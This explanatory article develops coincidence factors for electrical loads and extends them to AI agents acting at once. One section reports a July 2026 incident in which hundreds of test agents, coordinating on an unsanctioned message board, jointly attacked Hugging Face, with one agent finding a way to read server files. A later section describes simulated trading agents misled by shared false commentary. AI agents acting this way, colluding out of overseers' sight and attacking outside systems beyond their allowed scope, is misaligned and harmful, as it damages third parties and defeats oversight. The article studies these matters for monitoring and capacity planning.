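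The same tables give a coincidence factor for whole classes. The January peaks of the company's four rate classes add up to 7,996 MW, but the classes drew 7,406 MW at the hour of the system peak, a factor of about 0.93. Most differences between individual customers average out in classes of this size. Much of the remaining gap came from customers with interruptible supply, who drew 305 MW at their own peak later in the month but only 62 MW at the system peak, probably because the company had cut some of them off.

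A 10% margin for a class of a million homes doesn't apply to a single street. The 350 meters were spread across the company's territory, which suits dividing costs between classes, but they are little help in estimating how much 25 neighbours' peaks vary from one street to the next. The margin also covers only sampling error, so it doesn't account for the chance that next January will be colder.

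### Simulating devices that are too new to meter

A utility that expects electric cars on a street can't wait for years of records, but it can estimate their combined load with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each car's behavior at random, adds up the loads and repeats this many times. The Danish study *Coincidence Factors for Domestic EV Charging From Driving and Plug-In Behavior* is a good example because it varies the inputs one at a time.

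The researchers began with Denmark's national travel survey and kept the weekday car journeys that started and ended at the same place. Each simulated car gets one of these journeys, which fixes when it comes home and how far it has driven. The distance determines the energy used, at 5.7 km per kWh. The probability that the car plugs in that evening depends on its remaining charge and daily distance. The researchers took these probabilities from a Nissan study of more than 10,000 cars. A car that plugs in charges at full power until its battery is full.

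The engineers simulated each car for 60 days and discarded the first 10, because every battery starts full. Then they drew a group of cars at random, added their loads, and repeated the draw 1,000 times. For each group they took the 99.5th percentile of load over time, which ignores the 6 highest hours of the 50-day run, and then the 99.5th percentile of those values across the 1,000 groups. They divided the result by the combined rating of the group's chargers to get the coincidence factor. The true maximum would be higher, but with so many random combinations it might reflect a coincidence that would almost never happen on a real street.

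The study's figure of less than 25% for more than 50 cars applies to 11 kW chargers. Charger power mattered most among the technical inputs, and for 100 cars the results were:

| Charger rating | Combined peak | Share of combined rating |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 kW | 133 kW | 36% |
| 11 kW | 220 kW | 20% |
| 22 kW | 286 kW | 13% |

(The study's table gives 38% for the 3.7 kW chargers, but 133 kW is 36% of 370 kW.) A car that has driven 40 km needs about 7 kWh, which takes nearly two hours at 3.7 kW and 38 minutes at 11 kW. Faster charging shortens each session, so sessions overlap less and the factor falls. But each charging car also draws more power, which outweighs the reduced overlap, so the combined peak rises. The 22 kW chargers need the largest cable, but a planner who looked only at the factor would conclude that they are the easiest on the network.

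Battery size and plug-in habits had little effect on the factor. Drivers with larger batteries may plug in less often, but they then charge for longer. For 100 cars with 11 kW chargers, the factor stayed between 20% and 23% whatever the researchers assumed about these inputs. Across that range, the combined peak still varies by 15%, from 220 to 253 kW.

The simulation's main weakness is that it draws each car independently. It includes drivers' shared habit of coming home in the late afternoon, because the travel survey records it, but it leaves out events that change many drivers' plans on the same evening. More runs make the estimate more stable but don't add correlation missing from the inputs.

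Simulated factors also need a clear definition. *Analyzing Simultaneous Charging Factors of Electric Vehicles Using Monte Carlo Simulation* (Nguyen and Le, 2026) defines its factor as the average share of vehicles charging over 24 hours, rather than the peak share. In its 2030 scenario for the Vietnamese city of Phu Quoc, nearly all of the 2,323 electric buses charge at once during the night, so the coincidence factor would be close to 1 if their chargers were alike. The average number charging is 843, or 36%. The paper reports a factor of 0.76, which matches neither the coincidence factor nor the average share.

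### Heat pumps and electric cars in Flanders

Once enough homes have the new devices, real readings can replace the simulated ones. Becker and colleagues used 42,089 residential profiles from 2022, with readings every 15 minutes. Of the homes, 862 had a heat pump and 1,924 an electric car. To imitate a feeder, the cable that serves a group of homes, they drew between 10 and 250 profiles at random and calculated the group's peak and coincidence factor. They repeated this 10,000 times for each case. Because all the readings come from the same year, a cold evening raises many of them together, as it would on a real feeder.

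They then compared feeders on which every home has a device with feeders on which no home has one:

| Device | Added peak per connection, 10 connections | Added peak per connection, 250 connections |
|---|---|---|
| Heat pump | 1.4 kW | 0.9 kW |
| Electric car | 2.3 kW | 0.9 kW |
| Electric car charging above 6.5 kW | 3.3 kW | 1.1 kW |

The electric cars roughly doubled both the feeder's peak and the average individual peak, so the coincidence factor hardly changed. At 250 connections, the factor was about 0.2 with or without cars, while the feeder's peak per connection rose from about 1 kW to about 2 kW. Dividing the peak per connection by the factor gives an average individual peak of roughly 5 kW without cars and 10 kW with them. Feeders with heat pumps also reached about 2 kW per connection, but with a factor of about 0.25 and individual peaks of roughly 8 kW.

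A coincidence factor is of little use to a planner who doesn't know the size of the individual peaks. A utility that monitored only the factor would have seen no change as electric cars doubled the load on its transformers. Becker and colleagues warn against interpreting the factor on its own.

The added peaks come from comparing different households, so they only approximate what a household would add by buying an electric car or a heat pump. Homes with electric cars had stronger grid connections on average and may have used more power even without the cars. The sample consists of customers who asked for detailed metering, and 76% of them had solar panels, compared with 18% of the Flemish population. The simulated feeders also combine homes from all over Flanders, so they don't reflect any habits that neighbours share.

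Peaks per connection also vary widely among small feeders. With ten heat-pump homes, the peak averaged 3.5 kW per connection, but the highest of the 10,000 draws reached about 6.5 kW. At 250 connections the draws differed much less, and almost all the heat-pump feeders peaked on the same day, the last of a cold spell in December. The estimate for large feeders therefore depends heavily on how these households behaved on that day, and drawing more groups from the same year cannot show how they would behave in a colder year.

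## When devices stop behaving independently

A group's coincidence factor depends on the conditions in which it was measured as well as on the devices, so the same heaters and car chargers can have a low factor one day and a factor near 1 the next. Engineers have studied two causes of such a jump in some detail: the return of power after an outage, and a price that makes the same hour cheapest for everyone.

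### Thermostats after an outage

Suppose 100 homes each have a 5 kW electric heater that has to run 40% of the time in today's weather. A thermostat switches each heater on when the room is slightly too cold and off when it is slightly too warm. The homes' cycles are out of step, so about 40 heaters are on at any moment and the group draws about 200 kW. More are sometimes on together by chance, and with K = 3 the combined peak is 273 kW. The individual peaks add up to 500 kW, so the coincidence factor is 0.55.

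Suppose the power fails for an hour. Every room cools below its set temperature, and when the power returns, all 100 heaters start at once. They draw 500 kW, 2.5 times their normal load, and the coincidence factor is 1. Engineers call this surge cold load pickup. Air conditioners cause it too. It can follow an outage of only 10 minutes, according to *A Two-Stage Service Restoration Method for Electric Power Distribution Systems* (2020).

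The surge lasts until the heaters have replaced the heat each home missed, about 2 kWh. Each heater supplies 5 kW, but 2 kW of that offsets heat the home is still losing. The remaining 3 kW warms the home, so the heater runs continuously for about 40 minutes. *Local Cold Load Pick-up Estimation Using Customer Energy Consumption Measurements* (Bajic, Bouffard and colleagues, 2024) estimates the duration for a single home by dividing the missed energy by the home's peak power. That would give only 24 minutes here, because it leaves out the continuing losses. Real homes differ in size, heater power and thermostat setting, so they finish at different times and their cycles drift apart again.

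On a colder day the heaters might have to run 80% of the time. The normal load is then 400 kW and the restored load is still 500 kW, only 1.25 times as much. But each home has missed 4 kWh and has only 1 kW of spare capacity to make it up, so the surge lasts four hours. The colder day is harder on a transformer despite the lower ratio of restored to normal load, because the overload lasts so much longer.

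*Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (2025) separates the loss of diversity, which lasts minutes to hours, from the few seconds of inrush that come first, as motors start and transformers magnetize. Basler Electric, which makes protective relays, puts the inrush at perhaps 4–5 times the current before the outage. The current then falls to 2–3 times the pre-outage level, most commonly about twice.

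### What utilities have measured

In *A Data-Driven Framework for Assessing Cold Load Pick-up Demand in Service Restoration* (2018), Bu, Dehghanpour and colleagues examined 19 outages in the US Midwest, all in warm or hot weather and lasting 33 to 136 minutes. Smart meters recorded the load when the power returned. To estimate what customers would have drawn without the outage, they used a model trained on earlier demand and temperature, which had an average error of 5–13%. The recorded load was 1.41 to 3.43 times the estimate, with a median of 2.5.

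Longer outages tended to give higher ratios. Two of the 19 outages happened at 29.5 °C, with ratios of 2.35 after 35 minutes without power and 2.88 after 77 minutes. As in the heater example, the most extreme temperatures gave the lowest ratios. The five outages at 37 °C or more had ratios of 1.41–2.06, while the eight at 31 °C or less had ratios of 2.35–3.43, probably because most air conditioners are already running in extreme heat, so few additional ones can turn on when power returns.

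Basler Electric says the current returns to normal in about half an hour after the surge, with wide variation. Hachmann, Becker and Braun (2022), in *Cold Load Pickup Model Adequacy for Power System Restoration Studies*, fitted exponential curves to 31 measured events and found a median decay time of 0.16 hours, or about 10 minutes. At that rate, 95% of the extra load is gone after half an hour, which agrees with Basler's figure. The mean is 776 hours, evidently because a few of the fitted curves hardly decay. Unlike in the Midwest, the size of the surge had almost no correlation with the length of the outage.

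Mixing different conditions can hide such an effect. In *Learning to Mitigate Post-Outage Load Surges*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) linked 30,046 outages in Indianapolis to smart-meter readings and tested whether surges were larger in areas with more electric cars, heat pumps, or solar panels and other small generators. Solar panels can add to a surge because they wait before reconnecting, so the grid has to supply the power they normally provide. When the researchers pooled all the outages, an area with more of these devices had the larger surge only about half the time, as if the devices made no difference. When they compared outages under similar conditions, such as long outages in cold weather, the area with more devices had the larger surge about 70% of the time.

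A model trained on these outages estimates how much each kind of device contributes. With heat pumps in 30% of homes, the pumps add less than a tenth of normal load if it is warmer than 15 °C. In very cold weather they add more than twice the normal load, partly because their backup resistance heaters also switch on. Electric cars matter most in the evening. With cars at 30% of homes, they add about 0.3 times normal load when power returns in the evening after a one-hour outage, and about 0.5 times after five or six hours.

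The small effect in warm weather is hard to reconcile with the Midwestern ratios of up to 3.43. Ordinary air conditioners may explain some of the difference, because the model counts only heat pumps in that component.

Load after an outage also depends on the kind of customer. In Agneholm's *Cold Load Pick-up*, field measurements show residential load starting well above normal and then falling back, while industrial load starts below normal and then rises, presumably because staff have to restart the machinery. Agneholm also simulated rotating outages, in which a utility short of power cuts off one area at a time, and found that they need careful tuning. The example of the 100 heaters suggests why. An hour's outage saves 200 kWh, but the homes then draw an extra 300 kW for 40 minutes, which uses up the saving.

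### One cheap hour, many separate decisions

A price can synchronize devices without any outage. Suppose that an electric car needs 8 kWh before morning, which takes about 45 minutes at 11 kW. The price changes every quarter-hour and is lowest from 02:00 to 02:45. A program that minimizes the owner's bill will charge the car at full power then. The program in the neighbour's car uses the same prices and chooses the same times, without any contact between the two. Both cars will charge together even if the price at 02:45 is only a hundredth of a cent higher.

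*Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks* (Hein, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) simulates this on a model of a rural German feeder with a 250 kVA transformer and 99 connections, of which 92 are homes and the rest small businesses. In the main case, 30% of connections have an electric car with an 11 kW charger, 30% have a heat pump and 30% have solar panels. The table shows the results for a winter week with 2024 wholesale prices. Every strategy that includes cars and heat pumps serves the same trips and heating demand.

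| Strategy | Peak load on the transformer, % of its rating | Hours above the rating |
|---|---|---|
| No cars or heat pumps | 37.9 | 0 |
| Every car starts at 18:00, or on arrival if later | 137.6 | 4.25 |
| Each car starts at its own random time around 18:00 | 78.5 | 0 |
| Each device minimizes its own cost | 253.2 | 7 |
| The same, with a time-varying grid fee added to the price | 253.2 | 7 |
| A central program minimizes total cost within the transformer's limit | 102.4 | 12.75 |
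| A central program minimizes the peak | 37.9 | 0 |

When each device minimized its own cost, the peak was more than three times the peak with random start times. It reached 633 kVA, or 253% of the rating. The 30 chargers and 30 heat pumps can draw 570 kW between them, so nearly all of them must have been running at once. Prices were low from midnight to 05:00, but spreading the load across those hours would not have lowered any device's cost. The voltage at the far end of the longest line fell to 87% of its nominal value, below the permitted minimum of 90%.

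Minimizing cost also produced a higher peak than starting every car at 18:00. With cars alone the difference was small, 143% against 127%. Heat pumps accounted for most of the remaining difference. For each additional 30% of connections that had a heat pump, the peak rose by about 110 percentage points when the pumps followed the price, but by only about 10 points when they followed the weather.

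Hein and colleagues repeated the simulation with prices from 208 weeks between 2022 and 2025, and the winter peak stayed between 249% and 263%. In every winter, spring and autumn week, separate cost minimization gave a higher peak than either unoptimized charging method. But in 16 of the 52 summer weeks, starting every car at 18:00 gave a higher peak than separate cost minimization. Most of those weeks had their lowest prices around midday, when the commuters' cars were away from home.

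The size of the peak depends more on the assumed heat pumps. Each can draw 8 kW, although heating a modelled home through the winter week takes only about 0.65 kW on average. Hein and colleagues chose such large pumps as a stress case. If the pumps were 3 kW each, all 30 could add at most 90 kW, instead of 240 kW. Varying the pumps' ratings, efficiencies and heat stores lowered the peak by only 1–3%, so the synchronization doesn't come from making the pumps identical. The programs also know a week's prices in advance, and the result for random start times comes from a single random draw.

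A 2024 study by Panda and colleagues, cited by Hein and colleagues, found a smaller effect. Across more than 1,200 public charging points in the Netherlands, charging at the lowest cost raised the peak by up to 16%. Cars at public chargers come and go, so perhaps fewer can wait for the same hour. Both results come from optimization models and don't measure how many households would let a program decide when to charge.

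Changing the price schedule did not reliably lower the peak in the simulation. German network operators offer a grid fee that varies with the time of day, and the simulated fee is high from 18:00 to 22:00 and low from midnight to 06:00. It made no difference in the main winter week, because the cheapest hours were already in the low-fee window. Across 104 autumn and winter weeks, the fee mostly shifted the peak to a different time. The week's highest load occurred in the low-fee window in 99 weeks with the fee, compared with 53 without it. The fee never reduced the peak to less than 89.8% of its former height, and in nine weeks it raised the peak by more than one percentage point.

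### Why old measurements fail

Suppose a utility had metered this feeder for years while drivers charged at their own random times. It would have recorded a peak of 78.5% of the rating and concluded that the transformer had spare capacity. Those readings would be accurate, but none would come from an hour when charging times depended on the price, so collecting more of them wouldn't help. The Danish simulation of electric cars has the same limitation, since its cars start charging as soon as drivers plug them in. The formula with correlation doesn't solve the problem either, because planners also estimate ρ from past readings.

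In the simulation, the heat pumps' individual peaks change as well. A pump that follows the weather draws at most about 0.8 kW, even in the coldest hour, while one that follows the price draws 8 kW in short bursts and stores the heat. All the modelled homes need heat at the same time, so the pumps have a coincidence factor of about 1 in both cases, and their combined load grows tenfold because each pump's own peak does. Many real heat pumps switch on and off at a higher power, and for those more of the change would appear in the factor. Each car charger draws 11 kW in both cases, but the chargers' coincidence factor rises. A utility that reused its old figures would have the wrong individual peak for the pumps and the wrong factor for the cars.

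Better optimization by each device can raise the joint peak further. Programs with accurate price forecasts would all choose the same cheapest quarter-hour, whereas differing forecast errors would spread the load. A larger heat store has a similar effect to better forecasts, because it lets a pump postpone more of its work until the price is lowest. Each improvement lowers the household's bill, and a test on one home would show only that benefit. The same could happen with AI agents that respond to a shared signal.

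### A separate factor for each condition

Outages recur, so utilities can learn from past ones if they keep readings from outages separate from those from ordinary days. Bajic and colleagues report that utilities still estimate cold load pickup, the surge in demand when power returns, by multiplying peak power by a constant for each type of customer. The researchers consider this method outdated. If the constant is too low, the surge can trip protective switches and prolong the outage.

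Bu and colleagues instead fitted the ratio of restored to normal load as a function of outage length and temperature. They needed at least eight outages to bring the average prediction error below 10%. *Massively Digitized Power Grid* (2022) reports that the Texas utility Oncor was testing a similar model for each of its feeders, and lists season, time of day, temperature and customer type among the factors affecting the surge.

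A new tariff has no such record, so a planner can either simulate how devices will respond to it or assume that they will all run at once, which means a coincidence factor of 1. Making that assumption requires no data on how devices respond to prices. On the German feeder, it gives a load of 665 kVA (the chargers and heat pumps at full power plus the highest household load), or 266% of the transformer's rating, which is close to the 253% from the simulation. An estimate based on years of data from before the tariff would have been less than a third as high.

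The planner then designs for the worst condition that could credibly occur. Bajic and colleagues list cold load pickup among the main factors that determine the size of the transformers feeding local networks. The worst condition can also occur on a summer day. When Hein and colleagues put solar panels on 60% of connections and left out the heat pumps, the highest summer load came at 11:00 on a weekday, when the panels were sending 128.9% of the transformer's rating back into the grid and every car that could have absorbed some of that power was away.

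Building for the worst case is expensive, so utilities also try to prevent it. The simulation's central program for minimizing the peak kept the load at 37.9%, the same as with no cars or heat pumps, but it needs data from and control over every device. The central program for minimizing cost filled the cheap hours right up to the transformer's limit. The program's limit didn't account for small losses, which left the transformer slightly overloaded for 12.75 hours of the week.

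After an outage, a utility can limit the surge by reconnecting customers in stages. Shi, Wang and colleagues projected how Indianapolis would recover from a citywide blackout in 2035 if electric cars, heat pumps and solar panels spread in line with national targets. If the utility restored 30% of the city's load within the first 15 minutes on an evening, the surge would have a 5.7% chance of exceeding the spare capacity. Restoring no more than 15% would keep the surge within that capacity. With random delays for car chargers, slightly lower thermostat settings and faster reconnection of solar panels, the utility could safely restore 20%, and the chance of exceeding capacity at 30% would fall to 1.9%.

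Some utilities rely on their customers to reduce the surge. *Cold Load Pickup* (2018), a notice from NL Hydro, the electricity company of Newfoundland and Labrador, asks people to turn down their heating during an outage and to wait 10 minutes after the power returns before turning it up again. If everyone waited exactly 10 minutes, the surge would just come 10 minutes later, so the advice works best if people wait for different lengths of time. Car chargers can follow the same instruction to the second, which is a good reason to give each one its own random delay.

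## Measuring how many AI agents act at the same time

A household's demand can take any value, but many of the things an AI agent does are yes-or-no: it deletes a file or it doesn't. For one such action, count the instances that take it in each time window. The largest of these counts takes the place of the combined peak. An instance's individual peak is 1 if it ever takes the action during the period and 0 if it never does, so the individual peaks add up to the number of instances that act at any time. The ratio of the two can be called the agent coincidence factor:

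agent coincidence factor = largest number of instances acting in one window ÷ number acting at any time in the period.

Like the electrical ratio, it is at most 1 and at least 1 divided by the number of instances that act.

The factor leaves out the instances that never act, so it needs a companion:

participation share = number acting at any time in the period ÷ number that could have acted.

If only one of a thousand eligible instances deletes a file, the agent coincidence factor is 1, because every instance that acted, in this case just one, did so in the busiest window. The participation share of 0.001 shows that the high factor is no cause for concern. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of all eligible instances that act in the busiest window, which is usually the figure capacity planners want.

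### Ten purchasing agents

Suppose a company runs ten instances that can order the same part from one warehouse, each up to its own limit. On one working day, from 09:00 to 17:00, they place these orders:

| Instance | Order limit (units) | Time of order | Units ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 09:02 | 10 |
| 2 | 50 | 09:04 | 10 |
| 3 | 50 | 09:14 | 20 |
| 4 | 50 | 09:16 | 10 |
| 5 | 50 | 09:48 | 50 |
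| 6 | 500 | 14:30 | 300 |
| 7 | 50 | none | 0 |
| 8 | 50 | none | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | none | 0 |

Six instances place an order. The agent coincidence factor depends heavily on the window:

| Window | Most instances ordering in one window | Agent coincidence factor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2 | 0.33 |
| 15 minutes | 3 | 0.50 |
| 1 hour | 5 | 0.83 |
| Whole day | 6 | 1.00 |

These windows start at fixed times (09:00, 09:15 and so on), so instances 3 and 4 fall in different windows even though they ordered two minutes apart. A 15-minute window that could start at any time would include the four orders placed between 09:02 and 09:16, raising the factor from 0.50 to 0.67.

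The participation share depends on which instances count as able to act, not on the window. Instances 9 and 10 have a limit of zero and could not have ordered anything, so six of eight, or 0.75, is a better figure than six of ten, or 0.60. The length of the period affects both measures. If the record stopped at noon, it would miss instance 6, so the participation share would fall to 0.63 and the 15-minute factor would rise to 0.60.

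A sensible window is the time the operator needs to respond. If the operator takes 15 minutes to notice a bad order and stop the rest, the 15-minute count is the number of instances that can act before anyone steps in. For an operator who needs a day to notice the same error, the agents' exact timing within that day hardly matters.

### Weighting by size or permission

These figures count an order for 300 units the same as an order for ten. To weight by size, one can replace the count with the number of units and use the electrical formula unchanged. The individual peaks add up to 400 units. The busiest quarter-hour now starts at 14:30, with 300 units, so the weighted factor is 300/400, or 0.75. The peak has moved from the morning to the afternoon and consists of a single order. When one member is this large, the weighted factor reflects that member's activity more than any tendency to act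 together.

The participation share can use the order limits as weights. The eight instances with permission to order have limits totaling 850 units, and the six that ordered have limits totaling 750, so the weighted share is 0.88. This version is useful when the concern is what an instance is able to do. It works well for spending limits, which have a unit, but less well for permissions in general. An analyst comparing an instance that can read a customer database with one that can delete it has to choose the weights, and another analyst could reasonably choose different ones.

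### How much coincidence comes from chance

Some instances will act at the same time by chance. A shared timetable is enough to explain the three early orders. Five of the six instances ordered between 09:00 and 10:00, perhaps because a stock report arrives at nine. When five instances pick times independently and at random within a single hour, three or more order in the same quarter-hour about 41% of the time. If all six had picked their times that way over the whole eight-hour day, this would have happened on only about 2% of days. The order times therefore give no reason to think that the orders were linked in any way other than the timetable.

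The comparison also has to use the right group size, because the factor falls as the group grows, for agents as for homes. Six independent instances spread over this day would have an average factor of about 0.24, and 600 would average about 0.05. With real logs, an analyst could repeatedly redraw the action times at random, keeping each instance's number of actions and the usual daily pattern, and count how often the resulting factor is at least as high as the observed one.

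Finance has a well-known measure that subtracts chance directly. Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny, whose version appeared in 1992, wanted to know whether pension fund managers buy and sell the same stocks at the same time. For each stock and quarter, take the share p of active managers who were buying, and compare it with the average share p̄ over all stocks in that quarter. The herding measure is

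H = |p − p̄| − (the average value of |p − p̄| if managers decided independently).

Suppose ten instances each approve or reject invoices, and they approve half of all invoices on average. Eight of the ten approve the invoices from one supplier, so the gap between that share and the average is 0.30. Ten independent instances would produce an average gap of 0.12, so H is 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18. If 80 of 100 instances had approved, the average gap for independent instances would be only 0.04, and H would be 0.26.

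Lakonishok and colleagues examined individual stocks quarter by quarter and found no substantial herding, except in small stocks. Their measure counts two managers as acting together even if one bought a stock in January and the other bought it in March.

The measure has two weaknesses that matter for agents. The first is that it is biased downward when few instances act. Suppose shared information raises each instance's chance of approving to 70% for half the suppliers and lowers it to 30% for the other half. The true shift is 0.20, but H averages only about 0.09 with ten instances and 0.16 with 100, because subtracting the full chance term removes too much when the instances really do lean one way. *Measuring herding intensity* shows that the true value lies between H and an alternative measure by Frey, Herbst and Walter. Bellando (2012), in *The bias in a standard measure of herding*,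 shows that an exact correction depends on unobservable quantities. Correcting for the bias doesn't always reveal much more herding, though. *Fund Manager Herding* adjusted for it using the holdings of 268 British funds and still found only modest herding in the largest and smallest stocks, and little elsewhere.

The other, more serious weakness is that the average p̄ comes from the same quarter as p, so the measure cannot detect anything that moves every stock in the same direction. If a faulty update made all ten instances approve every invoice on one day, p and p̄ would both be 1 and H would be zero. For agents, the baseline should come from other days, because otherwise the measure will miss the event that an operator most needs to detect.

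### Actions that don't add up

The effects of agents' actions often can't be added the way electrical loads can. Ten heaters load a cable ten times as much as one, but ten instances deleting the same file cause no more loss than one would. Counting actions can also understate a problem. If one instance finds a password and another uses it, each action happens only once, but the harm comes from the combination. An email to a colleague and a payment to a stranger have no common unit, so a coincidence factor for "everything the agents do" would be meaningless.

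Actions of one type can be added together by measuring how much of one shared resource each uses up. For example, orders use a warehouse's packing capacity, requests use an online service's quota, and proposals that need approval use a reviewer's time.

The choice of resource can change when the overload occurs. If the warehouse can pack 200 units in a quarter-hour, the ten purchasing agents overload it at 14:30 with a single order for 300 units, while the morning rush of 40 units is within its capacity. If a clerk has to check every order by hand and can do two in a quarter-hour, the overload comes at 09:00, when three small orders arrive, and the large order at 14:30 causes no delay. Electropedia's rule is that a coincidence factor must specify the level of the system. For agents, this means it must specify the action and the resource.

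Even then, the damage may not be proportional to the total, just as the heat in a cable isn't proportional to the load. A planner can handle this by first finding the total and then working out its effect.

Some harms do not use up a shared resource. When many instances give customers the same wrong medical advice, each customer is harmed separately, whether the mistakes happen within an hour or over a year. For such errors, the participation share is still useful, but the agent coincidence factor adds very little.

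### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

The participation share depends heavily on which agents are counted in the denominator. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been communicating on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, roughly 1,200 agents used the board between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. With the board's users as the denominator, the participation share was about 0.58.

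The same report allows at least two other denominators:

| Agents that count as able to join | Number | Participation share |
|---|---|---|
| Used the board at any time from 8 to 13 July | about 1,200 | 0.58 |
| Were on the board for at least four hours before the attack began | 533 | over 0.9 |
| Launched in the test, supposing there were 20,000 | 20,000 | 0.035 |

METR says only that "tens of thousands" of agents were launched, so the last row is an illustration. The 533 agents were already on the board when the attack began, so they are the best guide to what an agent does when others around it start an attack. The full number launched gives the share of all agents in the test that took part, but most of them never used the board. The middle figure of 0.58 is the hardest to interpret, because some of the 1,200 agents may have stopped running before the attack began, and others may have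 arrived when it was nearly over.

None of these figures is a coincidence factor, which requires the largest number of agents taking part in a single window. The 700 is a total over several days. METR reconstructed approximate times for the agents' actions, so someone with the data could calculate a coincidence factor. It would probably be close to 1 for a one-day window, since METR describes the vast majority of the agents on the board as taking part by the afternoon of 11 July, but it could be much lower for a one-minute window.

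At about 04:40 UTC on 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. The share of agents on the board taking part then rose from about 20% to over 90%, climbing rapidly from about 06:00, with a large jump in activity around noon. The agents joined over hours rather than all at once, as heaters do after an outage. One would expect this slower rise when each agent has to read a message before it follows.

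At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at the same time, and METR thinks an outside process probably ended them. If the action being measured is "stopped running", those agents have a coincidence factor near 1 even with a short window, probably because of a common cause unrelated to the messages. The stoppage also left fewer agents to take part, which partly explains why participation fell on 12 July.

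Neither 0.58 nor 0.9 is a reliable estimate of the share to expect in another group of agents. These agents communicated, many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and about 95% of those in the attack were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model. The counts can't separate the effects of communication, a shared situation and a shared model. Correcting for chance wouldn't help, because independent agents would almost never pick the same company to attack on the same day. The counts are also approximate, because METR had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents it describes as often unreliable.

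### Trading agents that read the same commentary

Apart from this incident, the most detailed numbers on joint action come from finance. Three 2026 studies simulate AI agents that trade or invest, without real money or markets. None reports an agent coincidence factor, but each is relevant to what would raise or lower it.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, first tested whether different language models depart from the correct trade in the same direction. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied a stock's recent trend, its volatility, the analysts' views and the gap between its price and its true value. They averaged each model's answers over five runs per scenario. Trading on the gap pushes the price towards the true value, so they removed the part of each answer due to the gap and compared what remained.

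If these remainders have variance σ² and average pairwise correlation ρ, the average over N models has variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N.

This is the formula for correlated homes, divided by N² because it describes an average rather than a total. The first term, ρσ², is again a floor. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 for a single model and the floor at 0.010, so ρ is about 0.48. The average of eight models would have a variance of about 0.011, compared with 0.003 if they were independent. Combining any number of such models would reduce the typical error, measured by standard deviation, by at most about 31%.

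The correlation was higher between models that score well on general tests of ability, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying from more developers doesn't address the main source of correlation. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are far from independent. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four developers, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same developer. With so few pairs, a real effect of sharing a developer could easily go unnoticed.

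Two other features limit how far the 0.48 applies to deployed agents. Averaging five runs removes some of the randomness in each model's answers, so single instances would probably agree less. Every model also saw the same scenarios, so the figure measures how similarly models respond to the same input, not how often deployed agents receive the same input at the same time.

In the second part of the study, language models traded one stock in a simulated market. The stock's true value started at 100, rose to 120 a third of the way through the 100 rounds, and fell to 90 after two-thirds. In each run, the language models were all copies of one model, and any other traders, called noise traders, placed random orders. Net buying raised the price and net selling lowered it. As language models replaced noise traders, the average gap between price and true value shrank steadily. With language models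 only, it was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model. Models that ordered more in response to a given gap did better.

Ross and colleagues then added eight pieces of market commentary to what every agent read in every round. When the commentary was neutral, with no consistent direction, all three models still priced the stock better than noise traders alone, and every order they placed moved the price towards the true value. In the other condition, agents read in all eight pieces that the displayed estimate of the stock's value was 25–30% too high and that they should trade on a lower one. The pricing error then rose with the share of language models in the market, reaching five to seven times the error with noise traders only when every trader was a language model. The share of the models' orders that moved the price towards the true value fell from 100% to between 42% and 68%.

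In both conditions the agents were copies of one model reading the same text. So a high agent coincidence factor isn't bad in itself. When many agents buy an underpriced stock together, they correct the price sooner, whereas a coincident peak on a power cable is always undesirable. Judging whether joint action does harm also requires knowing whether the agents are right.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sharing the commentary. Isolating it would require a third condition in which each agent reads a different false story, some too optimistic and some too pessimistic, so that the errors could cancel. The experiment also had only three runs per condition. The size of the effect depends on how readily these models followed an instruction to distrust the displayed value, and a newer model might follow it less readily.

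### Selling rules and model concentration

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, points to a different cause of joint action. It simulates a market of 20 stocks in which AI agents manage money for many clients. The agents follow programmed rules and are not language models. Their opinions about stocks are random numbers, with correlations set to match measurements on real models, including the 0.48 from Ross and colleagues. The stocks' underlying returns come from 33 years of real data.

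Each simulated agent shifts money between stocks according to its opinions, which it partly shares with other agents on the same provider's model. It also runs an automatic risk check every day. Half the agents reduce their holdings when the market becomes more volatile, and 30% halve their holdings when the client has lost more than 15%. Kohli measures how far the agents themselves push down the whole market over five days, and uses the fall that is exceeded in only the worst 1% of five-day periods.

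With agents managing 5% of the market, this fall is about 1.4%. It grows with the agents' share, from 0.6% when they manage 1% of the market to 2.2% at 15%. It hardly depends on how many providers supply the models. Kohli tried several ways of reducing it:

| Change | Effect on the agent-caused fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant provider | +0.2% (±5) |
| Opinions that depend more on the individual client | +3% to +6% |
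| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| A cap on the agents' daily trading after heavy trading | −35% |
| Different risk thresholds for different clients | −52% |
| The last three changes together | −63% (±4) |

Agents acting on opinions mostly move money from one stock to another, so even when they share an opinion, their buying and selling roughly cancel across the market. The risk checks, which all respond to the same volatility, make agents sell everything at once. The remedies that work are similar to the random delay for car chargers. The market also falls less with an older kind of automated adviser, which holds the same opinions but reviews each client once every 21 trading days on a staggered schedule. The always-on agents cause a fall 1.5 to 1.9 times as large.

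However, the result about providers depends on this model's assumption that the risk rules are the same whichever provider an agent uses. Changing providers therefore can't change when agents sell. If language models determined when to sell instead, copies of the same model might well sell at the same time, and the number of providers would matter more. Kohli acknowledges that the agents follow rules and that large-scale data on real trading by such agents don't yet exist.

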